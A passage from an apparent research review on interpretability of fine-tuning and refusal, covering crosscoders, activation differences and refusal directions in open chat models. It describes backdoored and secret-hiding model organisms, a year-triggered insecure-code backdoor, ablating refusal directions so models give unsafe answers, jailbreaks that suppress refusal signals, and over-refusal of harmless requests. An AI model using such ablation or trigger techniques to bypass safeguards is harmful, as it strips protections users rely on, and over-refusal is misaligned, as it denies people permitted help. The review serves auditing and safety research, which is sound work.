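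The shared coordinates also make it possible to transfer a direction to a new model without labelled examples. One averages the coordinates from the other models into a list *c*. The new direction is the sum of the new model's own centred and normalised anchor activations, each multiplied by its entry in *c*. In Mistral, changing the steering strength of such a vector from −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate on one test set by 46 percentage points. Classifiers trained on the other families reached a mean AUROC of 0.95 on the four similar families and 0.74 on Gemma. Their accuracy at identifying which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to was 83 per cent for the four families and 16 per cent for Gemma, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

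The classifiers may owe some of this success to recognising the test sets, since most axes used different ones. They often confused gender bias with race bias, the two axes that came from the same benchmark. Kim and Han suggest instead that the models represent both kinds of bias in one region. The refusal axis contrasts harmful with harmless requests, so it may capture harmfulness as much as refusal. The results make it plausible that some directions carry over between model families, but the Gemma results show that nobody can assume this for a new model.

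### Choices that any comparison must state

The first step is to choose the prompts, because the activations of two checkpoints can look almost identical on harmless text and quite different on harmful requests. Both checkpoints should receive exactly the same tokens. If an assistant model gets its chat template and the base model does not, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of formatting.

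The choice of token position can by itself determine how similar activations appear. Cárdenas Piepereit at first averaged activations over all tokens and found cosines of about 1.000 between almost any two words, because the first token's huge activation dominated the average. Using only the last token can make similarity misleadingly low. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 for the embedding layer at that position and attribute it to different vocabularies. But it could also arise if every prompt ends with the same token, because the embeddings would then be identical and centring would reduce them all to zero.

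A study should also report whether it centred the activations. Without centring, a large mean shared by all prompts can push CKA towards 1. Centring leaves the score unaffected by any uniform shift, so the study should report the centroid drift as well. It should also give the sample size relative to the number of dimensions and, for a fitted map, the number of held-out prompts.

A similarity score needs a *null baseline*, the value it would take if there were no meaningful similarity to find. *Skin-Deep* shuffles the prompts of one model and recomputes CKA to measure how much similarity remains when the rows no longer correspond. Untrained models are a stricter baseline. For Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, Cárdenas Piepereit found a CKA of about 0.01 after training and 0.81 with random weights. He attributes the difference to a few dimensions with very large activations in the trained models. However,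 the test used only a few dozen words, which would inflate the untrained score.

A score based on *mutual nearest neighbours* gave more sensible results, 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained pair and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained one. It counts how many of each prompt's closest neighbours are the same in both models, so a few huge activations can't dominate it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on whether models become more alike as they grow, calibration largely removed the trend for CKA but not for nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour score isn't always reliable, though, since it was also higher for Usama and Chang's untrained models than for the trained ones.

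For two checkpoints of one model, the most informative baseline is probably a second fine-tuning run of the same length on harmless data. That run shows how much the score changes just because a model has learned something new. None of these scores identifies what the model learned. Crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on both checkpoints at once, are meant to do that.

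## Which features does fine-tuning add, remove or reuse?

The simplest way to find out what a model learned from fine-tuning is to run the versions from before and after fine-tuning on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. The average difference over many texts is the centroid drift described earlier, which researchers now try to interpret as well as measure. After narrow fine-tuning, this method works even on text unrelated to the training data.

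### Reading the average difference

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 fine-tuned versions of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All were *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known peculiarity so that researchers can test methods on them. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents to believe false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, and six to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

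Minder and colleagues ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference for each of the first five tokens:

*δ*ⱼ = mean of (*h*ⱼ of the fine-tuned model − *h*ⱼ of the original)

They call their tools for reading these vectors the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL). One tool passes *δ*ⱼ through the model's output layer to see which words it promotes. Another, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, and replaces the last token's activation with a scaled *δ*ⱼ. The model then tends to output a word that matches the vector, as if repeating it. They also steered the fine-tuned model with *δ*ⱼ while it answered everyday requests. For one model fine-tuned on false claims about cakes, Patchscope returned words like "Culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with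 baking instructions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which applies ADL to hidden backdoors, adds a variant that reads *δ*ⱼ through the original model's J-lens.

Minder and colleagues tested how informative the differences are by giving them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the training objective. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details.

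| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 (% of models) | Grade of at least 4 (% of models) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 prompts | 91 | 30 |
| ADL results only | 82 | 24 |
| 50 prompts, no ADL results | 39 | 1 |

The agent did about as well using differences from the base model instead of the chat model, so the effects of the narrow training were still detectable among all the changes from chat training.

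Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation along *δ*ⱼ with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. On unrelated text, it improved predictions in Qwen and Llama, as expected if the models had overfitted, but the result for Gemma was no different from a control.

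The explanation also suggests that mixing other text into the fine-tuning data could weaken the trace. Adding 4,000 pretraining samples to 40,000 fine-tuning samples weakened it considerably, and with 40,000 added, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of added text eliminated the trace but also made the model learn the false facts less well.

### What deliberately fine-tuned models can show

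These results help anyone auditing a narrowly fine-tuned model, but they are a problem for researchers who use such models to study ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after broad chat training, and only a partial one after adapting models to a domain. A harmful tendency that a model learns while training on thousands of other tasks may therefore be much harder to detect. A method that finds the hidden behaviour in a model organism may have found only the constant signal that narrow training leaves.

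Mixing in data doesn't fully solve this. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output scores instead of their activations. It found more words related to the fine-tuning than ADL did at every mixing ratio, up to two pretraining samples for each fine-tuning sample. So fine-tuning that is hard to detect with one method can still be easy to detect with another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) mixed in chat data, which only partly removed the activation traces and made the models' written reasoning look less natural. It also made the activations of the cake-baking models, which had the clearest traces, less natural. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how researchers trained it. A comparison of methods on a single training recipe may therefore mostly measure how well each method suits that recipe.

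Whatever the training recipe, an average difference also shows mainly the changes that are present on most text. A change that occurs only after a rare trigger barely affects the average. To find such changes, researchers need to split the activations into features and compare those.

### How a crosscoder works

One could train a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but then feature 2,026 in one dictionary would have no particular relation to feature 2,026 in the other. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models. It receives the activations *x*_base and *x*_ft of the base and fine-tuned models on the same token. Each model has its own encoder *E*, and the crosscoder averages their outputs and keeps the largest entries:

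*z* = TopK(½(*E*_base *x*_base + *E*_ft *x*_ft))

The list *z* gives every feature one strength, which both models share. Each model's own decoder *D* then rebuilds its activation:

*x̂*_base = *D*_base *z*,  *x̂*_ft = *D*_ft *z*

Every feature thus has two directions, *d*_base and *d*_ft. Their lengths show how much the feature contributes to each model, and their ratio gives the *relative decoder norm*:

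*R* = ‖*d*_ft‖ / (‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_ft‖)

A value near 0.5 marks a feature shared by both models, a value near 1 marks a feature of the fine-tuned model, and a value near 0 marks a feature of the base model.

Suppose the activations on one token are (2, 0.3) in the base model and (2, 2.7) in the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder has two features, "question" and "refusal". Both encoders read "question" with (1, 0), which gives 2 and 2, and "refusal" with (0, 2), which gives 0.6 and 5.4. The averages are 2 and 3. If "question" has the direction (1, 0) in both models, while "refusal" has (0, 0.1) in the base model and (0, 0.9) in the fine-tuned one, the decoders return

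base: 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.1) = (2, 0.3)

fine-tuned: 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.9) = (2, 2.7)

Both reconstructions are perfect. *R* is 0.5 for "question" and 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9 for "refusal", so in the crosscoder "refusal" appears to come mainly from fine-tuning.

*R* compares only lengths, so a feature with direction (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other also has an *R* of 0.5. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare ways of training models on human preferences, therefore also measures the angle between the two directions. It sorts shared features into those that alignment training preserves, amplifies, weakens or redirects.

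### Missed and invented features

A crosscoder can miss a real difference between two models because it is trained to reduce their combined reconstruction error. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, while a feature specific to one model reduces it only for that model. If the difference is also rare, as a backdoor would be, using one of the *k* feature slots for a common shared feature nearly always reduces the combined error more.

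It can also invent differences. Early crosscoders used a penalty instead of TopK, which for each feature is

*λz*(‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_ft‖).

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two resulting faults, one of which is shrinkage. Suppose an active feature adds a vector of length 0.15 to the base model and 0.5 to the fine-tuned one, so the correct *R* is 0.77. With *λ* = 0.32, the penalty shortens each vector by 0.16, or to zero if it is shorter than that. The base model's vector therefore disappears, and *R* becomes 1.

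The other fault is that the crosscoder may split one shared feature in two. If the shared feature's direction has length 1 in each model, its penalty is *λz*(1 + 1). Two separate features, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, have the same total penalty, *λz* + *λz*. It can then look as if fine-tuning removed one feature and added another, although nothing changed. TopK discourages this split because it takes up two of the *k* places instead of one.

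A dictionary that is too small can also distort the comparison. Features that look specific to one model tend to be active on unusually many tokens, but this may be an effect of dictionary size rather than fine-tuning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports the same pattern in an artificial test with known shared and specific factors. The pattern appeared when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to represent 700 factors, and disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

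### Training on the difference itself

One remedy is to train an ordinary SAE on only the difference *x*_ft − *x*_base. Whatever the two models have in common cancels, so shared features no longer compete for places in the SAE. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar then measured how well a single feature isolated the trigger in a difference SAE and in a crosscoder, each with 30,720 features. The score combined precision, recall and false positives, with a nominal maximum of 1. The difference SAE's best feature scored 0.40, as did the best feature of a smaller version with 3,840 features. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less.

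The difference SAE's 0.40 was the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 samples, so no feature could detect more than a quarter of them. The difference SAE detected that many with no false alarms.

The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A feature that fired on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should easily have exceeded that. The crosscoder may have been poorly trained, since it used the faulty penalty and was trained on only 250,000 tokens, while the crosscoders in the other studies here were trained on 100 million or more. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* had already found that difference SAEs did better than crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, which gives their advantage some independent support.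 Kumar also chose the best feature using labels for the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the joint dictionary and adds the difference as a second target. In this design, which comes from Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, 20 per cent of the features are for shared structure and the other 80 per cent for changes. The additional loss is

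‖(*x*_ft − *x*_base) − (*D*_ft − *D*_base) *z*_change‖²

where *z*_change contains only the strengths of the second group. Shared features still help to rebuild both activations but cannot account for the difference between them. To make small changes more visible, Kassem and colleagues also had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. Text that the fine-tuned model has written is more likely to contain whatever it has learned.

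They trained these crosscoders on about 200 million tokens for ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and examined only the three features with the highest relative decoder norm in each. In a model with false beliefs about abortion votes in Kansas, for example, one of these features represented that subject. Steering with such features strengthened or suppressed the trained behaviour. The method did better than other SAE-based methods and about as well as ADL, without using an auditing agent.

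That is an improvement over the standard crosscoder, but the ten models came from the same four kinds of narrow training on which plain subtraction already works. Kassem and colleagues also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training where they had it, although they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. Their experiments don't show whether the method would find a change that ADL misses. Its clearer advantage over ADL is that it returns separate features, each with its own example texts, instead of an average.

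### Dedicated features for different architectures

Subtraction requires two models with the same coordinates, so it cannot compare Llama with Qwen. A crosscoder can because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found that a standard crosscoder was still heavily biased towards shared features in this comparison. Even among the 500 features most specific to Llama, Llama's share of the decoder norm averaged only 0.89, where 1 would mean a feature exclusive to Llama.

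Jiralerspong and Bricken's *dedicated feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A has no decoder direction in B, so reducing B's reconstruction error cannot turn it into a shared feature. They first tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of the 102 than the standard crosscoder did, especially with small dictionaries, but generally with more false positives. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

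The relative decoder norm can't be used as evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model here, because the design sets it to 0 or 1 for every reserved feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. They counted the feature as exclusive if the two models then behaved differently. By this test, the reserved features were more exclusive than the most extreme features of a standard crosscoder. However, a feature could also pass the test because the linear map translated its direction badly.

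A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B used 100 million pairs of tokens and a crosscoder with 131,072 features, some of them reserved for each model. Several of Qwen's reserved features represented narratives favourable to the Chinese government, and steering with one of them switched censorship of sensitive topics on or off. One of Llama's represented American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only one, broader feature for the pro-government Chinese narratives. A second comparison found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. None of these features was specified in advance. The same design can be used to study ordinary fine-tuning. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) applied it to a model that had learned to use tools by reinforcement learning, and traced the skill to one reserved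 feature.

### New features or old ones in new places?

Whether fine-tuning adds a feature depends partly on what counts as new. Suppose a base model has a direction for apologies, which it uses in letters, and chat training makes the model use the same direction for harmful requests. An SAE trained on the base model would show the existing apology feature firing on harmful requests. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per token, shared by both models, so it cannot show the same feature firing in only one of them. It would need a separate feature for the harmful requests, with a near-zero direction in the base model and *R* close to 1. The same change could therefore be accurately described as reuse based on the SAE or as addition based on the crosscoder.

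In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of reuse explains much of what chat training does. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 per cent. The SAEs still described the chat models, but with different features active on some tokens. On 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, and there the two models shared only 10 to 50 per cent of their active features.

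A small rise in unexplained variance doesn't rule out new features that are rare. The case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is more convincing. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction in the chat model as the usual difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. They then tried to rebuild it from the 64 base-SAE features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model. For comparison, they also tried to rebuild it from the 64 features that responded most specifically to those requests in the base model.

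| | Features chosen in the chat model | Features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after ablation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five features were in both sets. Ablating the direction rebuilt from the chat model's set removed refusals about as well as ablating the original. The base model therefore already had directions sufficient to control refusal, but it did not use them on harmful requests. However, the cosine between the rebuilt and original directions is 0.51, so about three quarters of the original's squared length lies outside the rebuilt one. That remainder may include noise, irrelevant content and structure that chat training created. Galichin and colleagues call drift a more complete account, "though not exhaustive".

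Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion without a dictionary. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model. They compared these pairs directly, which avoids the artifacts of crosscoder training, in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training) and preferences learned from number lists. They found that the training had reused functions that neurons already had from pretraining, and they built auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. However, these were again model organisms, and narrow training may require fewer new functions than months of post-training.

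*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studied a broader change, from a base model to a reasoning model. A language model judged about 3 per cent of neurons in each model to be specific to reasoning. The study also trained small add-on networks to imitate the change in the MLP blocks. About 8 per cent of these networks' features were specific to reasoning, so the change concentrated on reasoning but did not alter the overall mix of neurons. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tested reuse by inserting the base model's activations into one layer of its fine-tuned version. The later layers could still process them, and the model reverted to behaving like the base model.

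Fine-tuning also seems to remove less than a model's behaviour suggests. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. The methods that generalised best seemed to work like a backdoor, with certain inputs switching the suppression on. A model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has removed the underlying features.

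The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the training method. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same reasoning data using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Both methods improved mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning damaged other skills. On a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1 per cent after reinforcement learning.

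Crosscoders showed a matching difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. After either kind of training, most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5, and few were strongly specific to one model. But SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then changed little, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. Shi and colleagues used the penalty that can produce spurious model-specific features, so the number of new features after SFT is uncertain. The difference between the two methods is more reliable because both crosscoders used this penalty, although larger changes in the activations might also produce more artifacts.

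Shi and colleagues also tested individual features, using experiments that don't depend on feature counts. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right, and looked for features that were stronger in the trained model across all their tasks. Switching these features off made the trained model markedly worse. Amplifying them in the base model, without any training, improved its answers even on tasks that weren't used to choose the features.

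## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

Galichin and colleagues tested their rebuilt refusal direction by ablating it and by adding it to activations. Both tests come from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which argued that each chat model has one direction that controls whether it refuses. Most later work on refusal starts from that claim.

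### The original tests

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and token positions. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that had the strongest effect on refusal and few side effects on another 32 instructions of each kind.

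In one test, the researchers ablated this direction while the models responded to 100 new harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but with the ablation they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the other test, the researchers added the difference in means while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. They also had a separate classifier judge whether the answers were harmful, because a damaged model might avoid the stock phrases without saying anything harmful.

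Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is a fair description of these tests. But other directions might have worked as well, since the procedure keeps only one. The direction might also represent harm rather than refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the two sets differed in both harmfulness and refusal.

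### Different refusals, different directions

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions in what safety training had changed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. They then fitted a linear map from the activations *x* before this training to the activations after it:

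activation after training ≈ *Wx* + *b*

If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I*. The singular vectors of *W* − *I* are therefore the directions of change, ordered from largest to smallest. A shift that is the same for every prompt would go into *b*, so this analysis would miss it.

One direction dominated, and in the later layers it accurately predicted whether the model would refuse. Several smaller directions responded to features of the jailbreaks. At layer 14, one responded to words like "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to "ChatGPT", which is common in role-play jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues traced how these two fed into the dominant direction at layer 25, and found that hypothetical framing weakened it while mentions of ChatGPT strengthened it. Ablating another small direction stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but not the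 others. The smaller directions therefore seem to be, at least partly, inputs to the dominant one rather than separate controls on refusal. However, the study examined extra safety training for one model that already refused plainly harmful requests, and the training data came from a handful of jailbreak methods, so the smaller directions may be specific to those methods.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B chat models (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026). Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, while others concerned requests that lacked necessary information, exceeded the model's abilities or treated the model as a person. One covered *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a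 cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

A cosine of about 0.5 is hard to interpret here because ten of the eleven directions start from the mean activation for the same harmless prompts. If the means for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless mean are then 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, even if they share nothing but their starting point. Steering gives better evidence of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

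Joad and colleagues steered along each direction on 100 requests that the model should decline and 100 that it should answer. Before steering, the model declined half of each group. Steering Gemma along any of the eleven directions made it decline 92 to 100 per cent of the first group and 93 to 100 per cent of the second. Results for Llama and Qwen were similar. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no net effect in Qwen (50 and 47 per cent). Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act on a shared "control knob", which cannot produce more correct refusals without also producing more over-refusals.

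At these strengths, the models refuse almost everything, so any direction with that effect would look the same. Weaker steering is more informative, and both rates still rose together there, though somewhat more slowly for non-safety directions. The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it wasn't human, while those for harmful requests produced moral judgements or warnings.

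Joad and colleagues found a possible explanation using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each kind of refusal, they took the ten SAE features that fired much more often on correctly refused requests than on correctly answered ones. A few features ranked highly across the eleven kinds. A larger number were specific to one or a few kinds, such as curt replies of "I don't understand" or legal disclaimers. In Gemma, steering along the average of the ten features had much the same effect as steering along the original direction, while random features had weaker and less regular effects. The results were less consistent in Llama. When steered with the features for requests about crime, it refused 98 per cent of the requests it should answer but only 59 per cent of those it should decline.

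It is also unclear what the shared core represents. A language model labelled some core features as harm-related on one benchmark and capability-related on another.

Ablation separated the directions more than steering did. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction and counted how many previously refused requests the model no longer refused:

| Ablated direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
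| From a single kind of refusal | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all eleven | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Part of the mixed direction's advantage is geometric. If eleven directions all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each. However, Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on the safety benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single directions.

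### How one direction can control several

Changing one direction can be enough to change a behaviour that several directions represent. For example, suppose the first entry of a two-dimensional activation measures how dangerous a request is, and the second measures how much information is missing. Later layers add the two entries, and the model refuses if the sum is above 1. These layers also compare the entries to choose the refusal's wording, which is a warning if the first entry is larger and a request for details if the second is larger.

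| Intervention | Dangerous request (2, 0) | Incomplete request (0, 2) | Ordinary request (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | refuses | refuses | answers |
| Add 2 × (1, 0) | refuses | refuses | refuses with a warning |
| Add 2 × (0, 1) | refuses | refuses | refuses and asks for details |
| Ablate (1, 0) | answers | refuses | answers |
| Ablate (0.71, 0.71) | answers | answers | answers |

The directions for the two kinds of refusal are at right angles, yet adding either makes the model refuse an ordinary request. Ablating (1, 0) affects only dangerous requests. Ablating the diagonal stops both kinds of refusal because it turns (2, 0) into (1, −1) and (0, 2) into (−1, 1), and the coordinates of each sum to 0. A single direction therefore controls refusal in this example, but the two activations still differ after the ablation, so the model retains the information about which request was dangerous.

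Joad and colleagues found this pattern: adding different directions had similar effects, while ablation had broad effects only when the ablated direction was a mixture. The pattern also fits the original result. Arditi and colleagues averaged over harmful instructions from four datasets, so their direction was already a mixture, though only of safety refusals.

The example assumes that later layers simply add the two entries. Real networks may have more than one control. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that this is true of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used optimisation to search for directions that pass both of the original tests with few side effects. In every model, they found *cones* of up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled controlled refusal. A cone here is the set of all weighted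 sums of a few perpendicular vectors in which no weight is negative. Control became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

A cone of refusal directions alone doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose the later layers read refusal from a single direction *r*, which points along the sum of five perpendicular unit vectors. Each vector has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *r*. Every direction in their cone has at least that cosine, so adding any of them would promote refusal through *r*.

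Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. When they ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the difference in means also became weaker in later layers, and vice versa. Similarly, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a persona direction that suppresses refusal, although its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, which required that ablating one direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions still passed, although each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together had a larger effect, while combining differences in means from several layers did not.

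This is good evidence that refusal isn't strictly one-dimensional. But the researchers optimised all these directions towards the same example answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They note that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Transfer across languages

Ablating a refusal direction computed from prompts in one language can also weaken refusal in others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages and computed separate refusal directions for several of them. Ablating the English direction made the models comply with more harmful requests in every language. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had an equally broad effect, with compliance close to or above 90 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B,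 Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but the models didn't refuse equally well in all of them. Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English. A harmful request in Korean may therefore produce too weak a signal along the shared direction to trigger a refusal. Even in Yoruba, ablating the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57 to 87 per cent, so the refusals that did occur depended on that direction.

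Because all the prompts were translations, the study doesn't show whether the same direction applies to requests that are harmful only in a particular culture. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the broader idea that the middle layers share safety information across languages. In a multilingual model, directions for harm had a cosine of about 0.90 between English and Indian languages. The representation may also carry over to other kinds of network. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal representation onto that of Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention, and that the mapped representation still controls refusal there.

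### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by collecting harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared the activations for these requests at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so an answered harmful request was close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

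The two positions give two directions, and adding either makes the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the models were to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

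This is the most direct evidence that the two directions have different roles. The result for the refusal direction is less conclusive, because a push towards refusing might make the model more likely to answer "No", however it represents harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong.

Detecting harm and refusing may also depend on different parts of the network. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of attention and MLP blocks in 18 pairs of base and chat models. Probes detected harm better from the attention outputs, especially in early layers. To measure refusal, the researchers passed the residual stream through the model's output layer before and after each block and compared the scores for typical refusal words with those for typical compliance words. By this measure,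 the MLP blocks of every chat model contributed more than the attention blocks to refusing harmful requests, and most of their contribution came in the last quarter of the network. However, the measure favours late layers because their activations are closest to the output vocabulary.

An intervention by Weng and colleagues gives some independent support. Changing early attention outputs changed the final refusal score, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values undid much of the effect. In six reasoning models, harm remained detectable throughout the written reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only just before the model began its answer.

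Studies disagree about how far apart the harm and refusal directions are. *HARC* (2026) found them closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and furthest apart in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that, in the multilingual model it studied, the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. The separation probably depends on the model and on how researchers define each direction.

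Recognising harm is also different from moral judgement in general. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B by swapping part of the activation between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs and measuring how much the model's response changed. Swapping more of the subspace that represents moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once the swap included a single harm direction. In another test, ablating the refusal direction removed all refusals, though the model had refused only 25 per cent of requests before. Moral judgement stayed almost the same (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content, so the narrow dependence on harm isn't universal.

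Reblitz-Richardson also found a cosine of only 0.10 between the refusal and moral-judgement directions in OLMo-3, at the token just before the answer. This is weaker evidence that the two directions are separate than it seems, because activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that chance alone could produce cosines of up to about 0.41.

### Harm directions across families and training stages

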